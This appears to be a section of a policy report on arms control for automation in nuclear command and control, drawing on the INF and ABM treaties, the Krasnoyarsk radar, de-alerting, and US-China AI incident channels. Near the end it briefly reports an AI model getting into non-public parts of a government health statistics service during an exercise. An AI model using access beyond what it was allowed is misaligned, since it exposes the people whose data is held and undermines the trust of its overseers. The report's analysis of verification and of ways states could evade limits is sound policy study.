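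Automation levels are also ranks rather than amounts. When a state moves a warhead from one missile to another, its total stays the same, and a rival can learn something useful from that total. Automation has no similar total, because the step from level 5 to level 6, where the computer no longer needs approval, matters far more than the step from level 8 to level 9.

A state could also evade a cap by dividing the work between programs. Suppose the treaty bans software that reduces the leader's options to one. The state could install one program that cuts twenty options to six, another that cuts six to two, and a third that removes any option the forces can no longer carry out. None of them is designed to leave a single option, but together they often would. The drafters could rate the whole chain instead, but they would have to define where it starts.

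A system's level of automation may also be quicker to change than the number of warheads on a missile. To put two more warheads on a missile in a silo, a crew has to open the silo and bring in lifting equipment, which satellites may photograph. An engineer might only have to change a setting to turn a recommendation into an order that takes effect after sixty seconds. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) make the same point about AI inspections in general in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. A state could update its software after the inspectors had left, much faster than it could build more missiles.

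A treaty on automation could usefully borrow SALT II's rule that a missile type counts as the most dangerous version its owner has tested. It could rate each system by the most automated mode it contains, whichever mode is switched on. The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would then count as automatic even while the president kept it in manual mode, so the parties would not need to argue about settings. However, SALT II depended on flight tests that the other side could watch, and engineers can test software indoors, out of the other side's sight.

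The other idea is to replace the level with something countable. A treaty could require every command post with a merged display to have a second display showing the satellite and radar reports before software combines them. Inspectors could count these displays almost as easily as launchers. Two inspectors would probably agree on whether a state had complied, though the rule would not ensure that officers looked at the second display or that its data were genuine.

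### The ban on intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. Scharre and Lamberth explain that several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile in this way because the other side could observe a missile much more easily than what it carried.

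By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Crews blew up, burned or crushed them while inspectors from the other side watched. Before destroying a missile, the owner could remove and keep its nuclear device and guidance equipment, so the treaty eliminated the large parts that inspectors could identify but not the secret ones.

A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling in one respect, because a single banned missile is a violation, as it was after the INF Treaty's deadline for destruction. Under a ceiling of 700 missiles, an inspector who finds one must also know about the other 700 to show a violation.

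The hardest problem was telling a banned missile from a permitted one. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and continued to assemble the intercontinental SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike from the outside but were not interchangeable. American inspectors therefore stayed at the factory gate around the clock for 13 years. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray missile canisters, and have a limited number of canisters opened. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at a plant in Utah.

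The same confusion could arise at missile bases, where an SS-20 might have been hidden among SS-25s. Fujimoto and Benz describe the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from a missile's warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so their radiation patterns differed. The method worked without anyone opening the missile, though Fujimoto and Benz overstate the resemblance when they call the two missiles "externally identical".

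The treaty collapsed in 2019 over a Russian cruise missile. Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist, writes in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that Russia denied that the missile's range violated the treaty, although flight tests suggested it did, and called the dispute a technical matter. The United States announced that it would withdraw and Russia followed, 18 years after the treaty's inspections had ended.

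### A ban on launch without human action

An equivalent of the INF Treaty for automation would ban any system able to issue a nuclear launch order without human action. It would share some of that treaty's advantages, since one proven example would be a violation and nobody would have to rate systems on a scale. The ban would cover a simple timer device as well as the most advanced AI, and states could still use software in early warning.

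The drafters would have to specify which human action they meant. A Soviet leader who sent Perimeter's preliminary command would have acted without yet deciding to launch, and so would a president who switched an American system to automatic mode. A stricter rule would require a person to approve the particular launch order after the warning or attack that prompted it. That rule would still allow Podvig's officer to turn his key in response to a red light, because it could not make him think before acting.

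The phrase "able to" would cause more trouble, because an automatic system could use the machines that already encode and transmit human orders, with one added connection from the warning computer. A ban on every system that engineers could convert in an afternoon would cover nearly all of them. If the ban covered only systems in their current configuration, a state could obey it during an inspection and break it the next day.

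Negotiators had to distinguish the SS-20 missile from the SS-25, and they could because the SS-20's three warheads give off different radiation from the SS-25's one. It's hard to think of a measurement that would show whether a launch order came from a person or a program, since a valid order from either could be the same string of digits. American land-based missiles can receive launch commands by radio from a crew in an aircraft, so a receiver in a silo doesn't prove that a machine can launch the missile on its own.

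Deleting a banned program would also be less final than burning a missile, because a state that deletes it in front of inspectors may have a copy elsewhere. Software also has no single checkpoint, such as a factory gate, through which all of it must pass.

Some parts of an automatic system are large enough to see, such as Perimeter's command rockets, whose test launches revealed the system to American intelligence. A ban on these rockets would be nearly as easy to verify as the INF Treaty, but it would not single out automation, because the rockets also carry orders given by humans.

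### Radars at the edge of the country

The ABM Treaty is a closer precedent, because it restricted early-warning systems themselves. It was meant to prevent either side from defending its whole territory against missiles. A country with such a defence might strike first and hope to shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left. The treaty originally let each side defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one.

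Large radars were the best sign of a nationwide missile defence to watch for, because such a defence needs them and they take years to build. But each side also needed large radars to warn it of an attack, and a radar that can detect warheads thousands of kilometres away could also help guide interceptors. The difference between a warning radar and a missile-defence radar lies partly in the computers and communications behind the antenna, which satellites can't see.

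The negotiators therefore regulated where the radars stood and which way they faced. Article VI bans new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing the sea can detect approaching missiles but loses track of them once they pass overhead towards cities and silos further inland. It is also exposed to an early attack. A radar in the interior that looks out over its own country could track the warheads for much longer and help interceptors to hit them.

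The treaty also limited the radars' technical properties. In the accompanying *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two delegations agreed not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, with a "potential" above three million. They defined potential as the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres. An antenna 45 metres long and 37 metres high, with an area of 1,665 square metres, would reach the limit at about 1,800 watts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. Any big radar would exceed the limit, so the exceptions mattered more. They covered early-warning radars at the edge of the country, radars for the permitted missile defences, and radars for tracking objects in space or for verification.

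Article V of the treaty even bans one kind of automation, "automatic or semi-automatic" systems for quickly reloading interceptor launchers, because a launcher that could fire again within minutes would make the limit of 100 launchers meaningless. The drafters could use the word "automatic" without defining degrees of it because they were banning machinery that moves heavy missiles, however much or little a person had to do to operate it.

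### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had a gap in its early-warning coverage to the north-east. Krepon, drawing on a book by the former Soviet officials Savel'yev and Detinov, explains that a site the treaty allowed, such as Norilsk in the Arctic, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. A site near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, would be much cheaper. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, with a cover story that the radar would track objects in space.

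An American satellite photographed the radar in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier, and later press reports put the start in about 1979. For at least two years, therefore, satellites had missed a building designed to stand 86 metres high.

The analysts found that the radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced north-east across eastern Siberia, where it would fill the gap in warning coverage. Its antennas tilted back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25 degrees, and an older type used mainly to track satellites combined antennas at several angles to cover the whole sky. The analysts concluded that the new radar was for early warning.

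That conclusion meant the radar was illegal. The treaty banned early-warning radars at that location and radars for guiding interceptors anywhere outside the permitted defence areas. Only a space-tracking radar was legal there, which is why the cover story mattered. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation because of its siting, orientation and capability. In February 1985 he called it a violation without that qualification. Neither finding required proof of what Soviet commanders intended to do with the radar.

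American officials argued publicly that the radar was well suited to managing a missile defence, a much more alarming use than early warning. Yet *Soviet Military Power*, a Pentagon publication, stated in 1986 that the radar would close the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. By the end of that year, Soviet officials had privately acknowledged that the radar's orientation contradicted the treaty.

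Moscow countered with accusations about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which are outside American territory rather than on its edge. Washington replied that it was modernising radars older than the treaty. In 1987 the Soviet government let American visitors tour the Krasnoyarsk site, which the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described as almost unheard of for a secret military installation. The tour did not settle the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that at a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the radar. The Soviet Union halted construction that October and offered to turn the site into a space research centre, but Washington insisted on demolition.

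In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the radar was for early warning, that the military had built it there to save money and trouble, and that his government would dismantle it. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that he suggested the military had misled civilian leaders, who needed some time to learn "the whole truth".

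The rule kept the radar from ever operating, but more than six years passed between detection and admission, and the outcome depended on a Soviet leader who wanted a treaty on strategic missiles enough to give up the radar. The radar was probably harmless, and a gap in radar coverage can itself be dangerous because it leaves satellite alarms from that direction unchecked. The treaty banned the radar anyway because each side could observe a radar's location but not its purpose.

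The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 in order to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

### What outsiders could see of automation

A limit on automation would need to target a feature that, like a radar's location, is visible, hard to change and closely tied to what the machines do. Scharre and Lamberth recommend looking for such features in military AI generally. For example, if states feared swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all small armed drones instead of trying to find out which ones were intelligent. The table applies this approach to nuclear weapons.

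| Possible rule | How a rival could check it | What it would miss | What it would needlessly ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, submarines or long-range torpedoes | Satellites and inspections | Automatic orders to ordinary missiles | Uncrewed craft that can strike only on a human order |
| No rockets that broadcast launch orders | Satellites and radars, during tests | Automatic orders sent by cable or ordinary radio | A backup route for human orders |
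| A crew with keys for every group of missiles | Inspections | A second route that bypasses the crew | Launch by a human crew elsewhere |
| Separate satellite and radar displays in every command post | Inspections | Software that alters the data before it reaches the displays | Very little |
| No large computing centres at command posts | Satellites, perhaps | Small programs, and computing done elsewhere | Planning and office work |

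The rule on uncrewed craft comes closest to the ABM Treaty's rule on radars. Aircraft with and without cockpits look different, and a government can't quickly convert one into the other. The rule would also prohibit the machines that Pranay Vaddi imagined, which search for targets on their own after a president approves an attack. But it would require Russia to give up its Poseidon torpedo, and it would not cover warning software or orders to missiles in silos.

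Computing power is a weaker proxy. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting specialised chips or large computing centres, and Baker thinks states could use mechanisms built into chips to verify limits on training very large AI models. These measures might work for a treaty on the most powerful models, but they would miss the main danger in nuclear command. Software that merges a few sensors' reports could run on an ordinary computer, and the box with a timer needs little or no computing power.

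The rules on crews and displays have a different weakness, which is that compliance does not physically prevent the forbidden use. A radar that faces outward cannot see behind it, but a state that keeps a crew with keys could still install another route to the missiles, and software further up the line could still alter what a second display shows. An inspector who found a crew would therefore have only weak evidence of compliance, though finding no crew would be strong evidence of a violation.

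### Testing automation against the conditions for success

Scharre and Lamberth studied arms control attempts from medieval bans on the crossbow to New START, and concluded that success depends on how much states want a limit and how feasible the limit is. A weapon's military value has the most influence on whether states want a limit, and they weigh it against the harm and instability the weapon causes. Many successful bans have covered weapons that were not very effective. A ban on automatic launch does fairly well by this test because most nuclear-armed states would lose little by accepting it, while a cap on automated analysis does badly. States may also refuse to give up a new technology before they know how useful it is.

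Clear rules make arms control more feasible. Scharre and Lamberth contrast "no gas", which every soldier understands, with "no AI", which depends on what counts as AI. "No launch order without a person" is almost as short as "no gas", though its terms are difficult to define. A table of maximum levels for four functions is much more complicated. The SALT and START treaties worked despite very complicated rules, but they had only two parties and governed what each side deployed in peacetime, when there was less pressure to break them. Governments would be most tempted to switch from manual to automatic control during a crisis.

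States must also be able to comply with a treaty. Early in the twentieth century they tried to restrict submarine warfare and bombing, and failed partly because submarines and aircraft could not fight effectively within the rules. A government could easily keep people in charge of launch orders, but it might find a limit on automated analysis much harder to obey, because it may not know which of its many sensors and networks contain software that filters or merges data. Shevardnadze's colleagues in the Soviet government apparently did not know the truth even about the Krasnoyarsk radar, a single large installation.

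Verification is the condition that automation meets least well. Scharre and Lamberth cite AI in nuclear command as an example of something an adversary probably could not observe. Fujimoto and Benz argue more generally that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent yet. Nuclear verification has a good record where its methods were strong. Baker found no known major failures under the INF Treaty, START I or New START, although undetected violations would not appear in that record. Verification under these treaties relied on measurements, inspections and counts, which work poorly on software.

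How good verification has to be depends on what a state could gain by cheating. If the Soviet Union had secretly built a nationwide missile defence, American missiles might have failed to deter it, so the ABM Treaty needed a rule that exposed cheating years before such a defence was ready. A secret automatic launch system would give its owner much less. The owner would have to admit the violation to use the system as a threat, and more certain retaliation harms only a rival that was planning to strike first. The main danger to other states would be an accidental launch, which they already face without a treaty. A ban on automatic launch could therefore be worth signing even if nobody could verify it well. A cap on automated analysis would need better verification, because a state that cheated could act sooner than its rival in a crisis.

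Agreement is also easier to get from two states than from all nine that have nuclear weapons. A ban on automatic launch agreed by the United States and Russia would cover the only known system of the Perimeter type. A limit on warning software would probably have to include China, because the United States would not want to restrict its warning of Russian missiles while China was free to improve its own warning systems.

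Scharre and Lamberth also found that states keep to limits mainly because they fear a rival will respond in kind, and that a treaty's legal status makes little difference. Because the United States had found the Krasnoyarsk radar, it could respond by refusing to conclude a new treaty, but it could not have responded to software it had never detected.

Baker points out that all the strongest systems of nuclear verification followed weaker ones, and that the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for intercontinental missiles, where more was at stake. He recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can strengthen later. For automation, the most plausible candidate is a ban on automatic launch with little verification at first. Verification might be limited to visits to launch control centres and a commission, like the one the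 ABM Treaty set up, where each side could question the other about what it had seen.

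## Agreements on operating practice as models

The United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements about how they ran their nuclear forces, such as when to warn each other and what to announce in advance. Diplomats call most of these confidence-building measures, because they reduce the chance of misreading without limiting anyone's weapons. Few of them included inspections. They may suit automation better than ceilings on weapons do, because how much a state automates is also part of how it runs its forces.

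### Reporting a strange warning

In September 1971, eight months before the first SALT limits, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects "unidentified objects", or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Other articles require notice of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and advance notice of missile launches that go beyond a country's own territory towards the other. According to a Federation of American Scientists summary, each side also promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and the agreement has no expiry date.

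Article 3 did little during the false alarms that followed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter about the November 1979 alarm after newspapers reported it. The Soviet Union kept its own September 1983 alarm secret, and the West learned of it only in the 1990s.

Article 3 arguably doesn't cover a warning system's own mistakes, which are the main problem that more automation might add. In the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors detected no objects and nobody had interfered with them. The missiles on the screens came from a misplaced test scenario and a faulty chip. Each government also decides for itself whether an event was risky enough to report, and reporting a false alarm means admitting that its warning system is unreliable.

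An equivalent for automation could cover software errors explicitly and use a trigger that leaves less to judgement. For instance, each state might report every false alarm that led its officers to call a threat assessment conference. The United States would have sent three such reports between January 1979 and June 1980. Each would have arrived too late to help with the alarm, which officers dismissed within minutes. But the Soviet Union could have checked whether its forces had reacted to American alert measures and whether its computers had the same weakness.

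The phrase about interference needs less revision. It doesn't specify who or what is interfering, so it would already cover someone feeding false data to a learned model in a warning centre.

### Hotlines and risk reduction centres

Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That December, as Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts, the United States proposed direct links between capitals at an international disarmament conference, and the hotline opened the next year. It carried typed text, because a phone call is easier to misunderstand, and each side wrote in its own language. During the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were flying to investigate an attack on the USS *Liberty*. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought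 the aircraft were joining the war.

A typed, translated exchange over the hotline takes longer than the few minutes a president may have to decide whether to launch on warning, so the hotline is most useful before or after a warning. Automation could remove even that use, because exchanging messages doesn't help if software can order a launch by itself. States could agree that people will write the messages and read them in full, not in a language model's summary.

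In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, connected by a link similar to the hotline but separate from it. The centers exchange the notifications that arms control treaties require and have no role in managing crises. They have probably lasted because this work is routine. A state could use them to announce that a learned model had entered service in its warning system and which of the four functions the model performed. The other side could not check the announcement, but it would know what to ask about.

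### Notice of missile launches

The 1971 agreement's requirement to announce launches had a large gap. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise led NORAD to call a threat assessment conference, but the Soviet Union apparently did not have to give notice because the missiles landed in Kamchatka, on its own territory. An agreement of May 1988 closed this gap. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

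The 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches has one of the better records. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving these notices. Each notice benefits both sides because a country that announces a test is less likely to alarm its rival. False notices are easy to detect because the other side's satellites show whether a missile flew.

Advance notice of a launch is useful only if it reaches the crews monitoring the radar. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket to study the northern lights, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

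Software could fix this by sending launch notices straight to the warning computers, which would then check each detected launch against the announced places and dates. But if a program dismissed every launch that matched a notice, an attacker could easily disguise a strike by announcing a test and firing at something else. A safer design would show officers the notice next to the radar track so they could compare the announced impact area with the missile's actual path.

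### The warning centre that never opened

In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers would work there together around the clock and share data on missile launches from their countries' warning systems, beginning with launches of their own countries' missiles. The two countries had already tried a similar arrangement over the New Year of 2000, when Russian officers sat with American ones in Colorado and watched American warning data in case the change of date caused computer errors.

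The center was due to open in 2001 and never did. Officials could not agree on whether Russia would tax the equipment the United States sent, or who would be liable for accidents during construction. Then relations worsened over missile defence. In 2009, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the project, but nothing came of it. The plan was probably never a high priority for either side, since governments can usually settle a tax dispute if they care enough.

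The center's military value was also uncertain. Each side would have filtered its data before sharing it, to hide how well its sensors worked. If the Americans suspected a Russian attack, a Russian officer's assurance that his screen was empty would not have reassured them much, since an attacker would say the same. The center would have helped more when the launch was a third country's missile, a research rocket or a test that had gone wrong.

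For automation, a shared archive might be more practical than shared live data. Learned models need examples of things that look like missiles but aren't, and each country has its own recordings of false alarms caused by sunlit clouds, falling debris or the rising moon. States could exchange degraded copies and use them to test their software. The copies would still reveal something about each country's sensors, but much less than a live feed would.

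### The detargeting pledge of 1994

The nearest precedent for a promise about software concerns what missiles' computers held in memory. On 14 January 1994, in Moscow, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. Because this was a political declaration rather than a treaty, neither legislature had to approve it. The missiles stayed in their silos and their crews remained on duty.

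The pledge changed the target settings of long-range missiles. These missiles need data on a target before they can fly to it, and before the pledge they kept their wartime targets loaded at all times. The United States removed the targets from its submarine missiles and its newest land-based ones. The computers of the older Minuteman III needed a target at all times, so technicians set them to points in the open ocean. Russia said it had given its missiles a "zero" flight plan.

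Crews could quickly undo the change because the wartime targets stayed in the launch centres' computers. The former launch officer Bruce Blair estimated that reloading them took about ten seconds, which is under 2% of even a ten-minute warning. Neither side could check the other's compliance, because the declaration provided no inspections and a missile looks the same with or without a target in its memory.

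The pledge offered some protection against a missile launching by accident, without anyone choosing a target. An American Minuteman would probably have fallen in the sea. The benefit is less clear for Russian missiles, because Blair reported that one launched without authorisation would revert to its wartime target. The pledge offered no protection against the more likely danger of a leader ordering a launch because of a false alarm, since crews would load the targets as part of carrying out the order.

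The detargeting pledge did better politically. Britain and China each made a similar arrangement with Russia in 1994, and the United States and China followed in 1998. In January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five nuclear-armed permanent members of the UN Security Council reaffirmed that none of their weapons were targeted at each other or at any other state. Since the pledges have lasted this long through such bad relations, they have probably never constrained anyone very much. Clinton told many audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. That was true if Russia had kept its word, but it suggested more safety than the pledge provided, because a crew could retarget a missile in ten seconds.

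States could make an equivalent promise not to keep an automatic launch mode switched on from day to day. A government could make this promise quickly and break it secretly. It would still be worth somewhat more than detargeting was, because it would put a person between a false alarm and a launch on an ordinary day, which detargeting never did. A public promise also becomes an order within the government, which officers would need a reason to disobey. But the promise would lapse when it mattered most, because the president in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal and the Soviet designers of 1985 both intended to switch to automatic during a crisis.

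### De-alerting and minimum decision time

Detargeting failed to give leaders more time because it could be reversed immediately. De-alerting means physically changing the forces so that they cannot launch without hours or days of work. President George H. W. Bush de-alerted 450 Minuteman II missiles in September 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded a week later by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert, both without signing a treaty. At the American silos, technicians pinned open a safety switch so that the motors could not ignite. Britain said in 1998 that its missile submarines would normally need several days' notice to fire.

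The times below are rough, and the longer ones apply to a whole force.

| Change to the missiles | Time to reverse it | Could satellites see the reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stored targets | Seconds | No |
| Pin open a safety switch in each silo | Hours to days | Perhaps, from the crews' vehicles |
| Heap earth on the silo lids | Hours to days | Yes |
| Store the warheads away from the missiles | Days to weeks | Partly |

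A delay like this gives leaders time to deliberate, whatever software their state uses. Suppose a model merges the sensor data, estimates a 99% chance of attack and recommends one response, which the leader approves in two minutes. If the missiles need six hours of work before launch, neither the leader's approval nor an automatic launch order can take effect immediately. An intercontinental missile arrives within about half an hour, so any longer delay would expose a false alarm, because no warheads would have landed. States would not have to define AI, rate the four functions or read any code.

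A state gives up launch on warning for every missile it takes off alert. This is a much larger concession than keeping a person in charge of launch orders, and a government that worries about losing its silos in a surprise attack will be reluctant to make it.

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that, when a crisis began, each side would want its missiles ready in case the other attacked, and each would see the other's preparations as a sign of attack. The Obama administration gave a version of this argument in 2010, when it decided to keep American missiles on alert. It feared that an adversary might strike before the United States had finished returning its forces to alert.

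This race would be more dangerous if each missile carried several warheads. As an invented example, suppose each side has 400 missiles off alert in silos and can restore 20 an hour. If one side starts secretly, three hours before the other notices and responds, it will have 60 missiles ready while the other has none. If planners assign two warheads to each silo, 60 missiles with one warhead each can attack only 30 of the 400 silos, which gives that side little reason to strike first. With ten warheads each, they can attack 300. De-alerting therefore seems much safer after states have removed the extra warheads from their land-based missiles, or if each side keeps submarines at sea that the other could not destroy even with a head start.

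The objection also has to be weighed against the present arrangement. By keeping missiles on alert, states avoid a race lasting hours but accept one lasting minutes, in which a faulty display can be decisive.

A minimum decision time would be a milder measure. A state could adopt a rule that no launch order is valid until a set time after the first warning, or build a time lock, like those on bank vaults, into its launch equipment. In the intercontinental case, the earlier estimates left the president 3 to 18 minutes to choose. A ten-minute minimum would fit within the longer of these times, but with the shorter ones it would prevent him from launching on warning. For a missile from a submarine close by, almost any minimum amounts to a promise to absorb the attack before responding. A rule on paper would be as hard to verify as detargeting. A time lock would be harder to get round if crews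 had to visit every silo to remove it, though it would add another machine that could break to the chain of command.

### Proposals for AI in nuclear command

Much of the recent work on AI in nuclear command returns to confidence-building measures. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a 2023 study sponsored by the US State Department's arms control bureau, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues saw "considerable obstacles" to a full arms control regime, partly because states don't yet know what they would gain or lose from the technology. They held a tabletop exercise with technical and policy experts and sorted the participants' ideas for smaller steps into four groups. For each group, they drew a scale from the version that takes the least effort and international collaboration to the version that takes the most.

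| Group | Least effort and collaboration | Most effort and collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on using AI | An official states that the country will not build a dead hand with AI | Nuclear-armed states sign a joint agreement |
| Safety and responsible use | An official promises national testing standards | An agreement sets shared standards, with inspections |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident | The American president uses a shared hotline to Russia and China |
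| Education and openness | A department briefs its own staff on AI | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |

The middle of the scale includes national declarations, bilateral commitments and standards that allies share. The scale helps a diplomat decide what to try next if a rival refuses a treaty. It doesn't rank the measures by merit, and a WhatsApp message that arrives in time could do more good than a hotline that nobody answers. It also combines effort and collaboration, which is a problem because some of the most laborious steps need no foreign partner. For example, a government could rebuild its warning centres on its own to keep the satellite and radar displays separate.

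Players in the exercise trusted advice from people more than advice from machines and tended to discount the software's output, the opposite of automation bias. Yet some were willing to leave the systems running during the crisis to see how accurate they were. That might be harmless in a game, but in a real command post it would put untested output in front of people with little time. Participants also wanted any AI in nuclear command to give decision makers more time to check for false alarms and deception, which is also the aim of de-alerting. The Institute for Security and Technology has since continued the work, and its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) announced four working groups, including one on norms and governance.

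### Fail-safe reviews

A state can also inspect itself through a fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of whether nuclear weapons and the systems around them are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States completed one in 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Such a review is one way for a government to honour its 1971 promise to keep improving its safeguards.

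In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that cover AI in every country with nuclear weapons. It describes a human in the loop as an insufficient safeguard, as other critics do. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe for a learned model. The article also notes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

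A review is attractive because it needs no agreement with a rival and no foreign inspectors. A government can let its reviewers see classified code, settings and training data that it would never show to an adversary. They could look for the faults that matter most, such as a shared program that makes two sensors fail together or a language model that omits a caveat from a briefing. Many governments probably don't know where their software filters data, and they would find it very hard to comply with a treaty until they had done a similar review.

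Other countries gain less from the review. They cannot tell how thorough it was, and a government might ignore the findings or use the review to certify a system it wanted anyway. The government could publish the questions its reviewers asked without publishing the answers. As a starting point, the European Leadership Network (2024), a London-based think tank, offers a framework that combines guidelines, training and unilateral pledges with a checklist of open-ended questions about new technology in nuclear command. If several states used the same questions, their officials would have something specific to discuss.

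### The US-China channel for AI incidents

China has never been party to the US-Soviet agreements, and its direct lines to Washington have a poor record. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little. If one side cuts a line in protest, it will be unavailable in the kind of dispute it was built for.

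The United States and China are now preparing a new line. In September 2026 they held an AI dialogue, the first within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round in November. The two militaries would also complete a memorandum on crisis communication. President Trump made clear that he did not want to share much technology, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up".

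In November the channel still seemed unfinished. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the US side, said the countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

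The November meetings did not visibly settle these questions. Military officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) follows the Chinese defence ministry in counting this as the working group's fourth meeting, which is probably right. UA.News calls it the first, but it was only the first since the September summit. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account described in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, though TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government explained how anyone would monitor this. The Taiwanese newspaper United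 Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an outcome.

The channel may never carry a message about nuclear warning. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's advanced AI models, and he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the talks as economic officials. The military lines would be a more natural way to report a fault in a missile-warning computer. But an incident involving an AI model could also affect nuclear warning. According to EconoTimes, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If an American model got into a network that supports Chinese early warning in the same way, officers in Beijing might take it for the opening of an attack. A quick message could prevent that, provided the Americans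 knew what their model had done and the Chinese believed them.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Risk Reduction Centers are one possible model, since their staff exchange routine notices whether or not anything is wrong. Washington and Beijing could likewise report minor incidents and exchange regular test messages. They could also borrow Article 3's wording on interference with warning systems, so that the channel covers at least one kind of incident that both sides have a strong reason to report.

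## What verification of automation would involve

Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, but TechRadar points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, there is nothing definite to verify. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and for automation much of that evidence would have to come from software.

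### Why software is hard to inspect

Software cannot be observed from outside the facility that runs it. A satellite can photograph a radar but not the program that interprets its echoes, and a command post looks the same whatever program it runs.

Engineers can copy and change software in minutes, which makes limits on automation hard to verify. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) discuss this problem for armed drones in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A drone that finds and ranks targets but waits for a "go" signal could become fully autonomous if someone flipped a software switch. They concluded that verifying the absence of an autonomous option was "virtually impossible" and that states would find the attempt far too intrusive.

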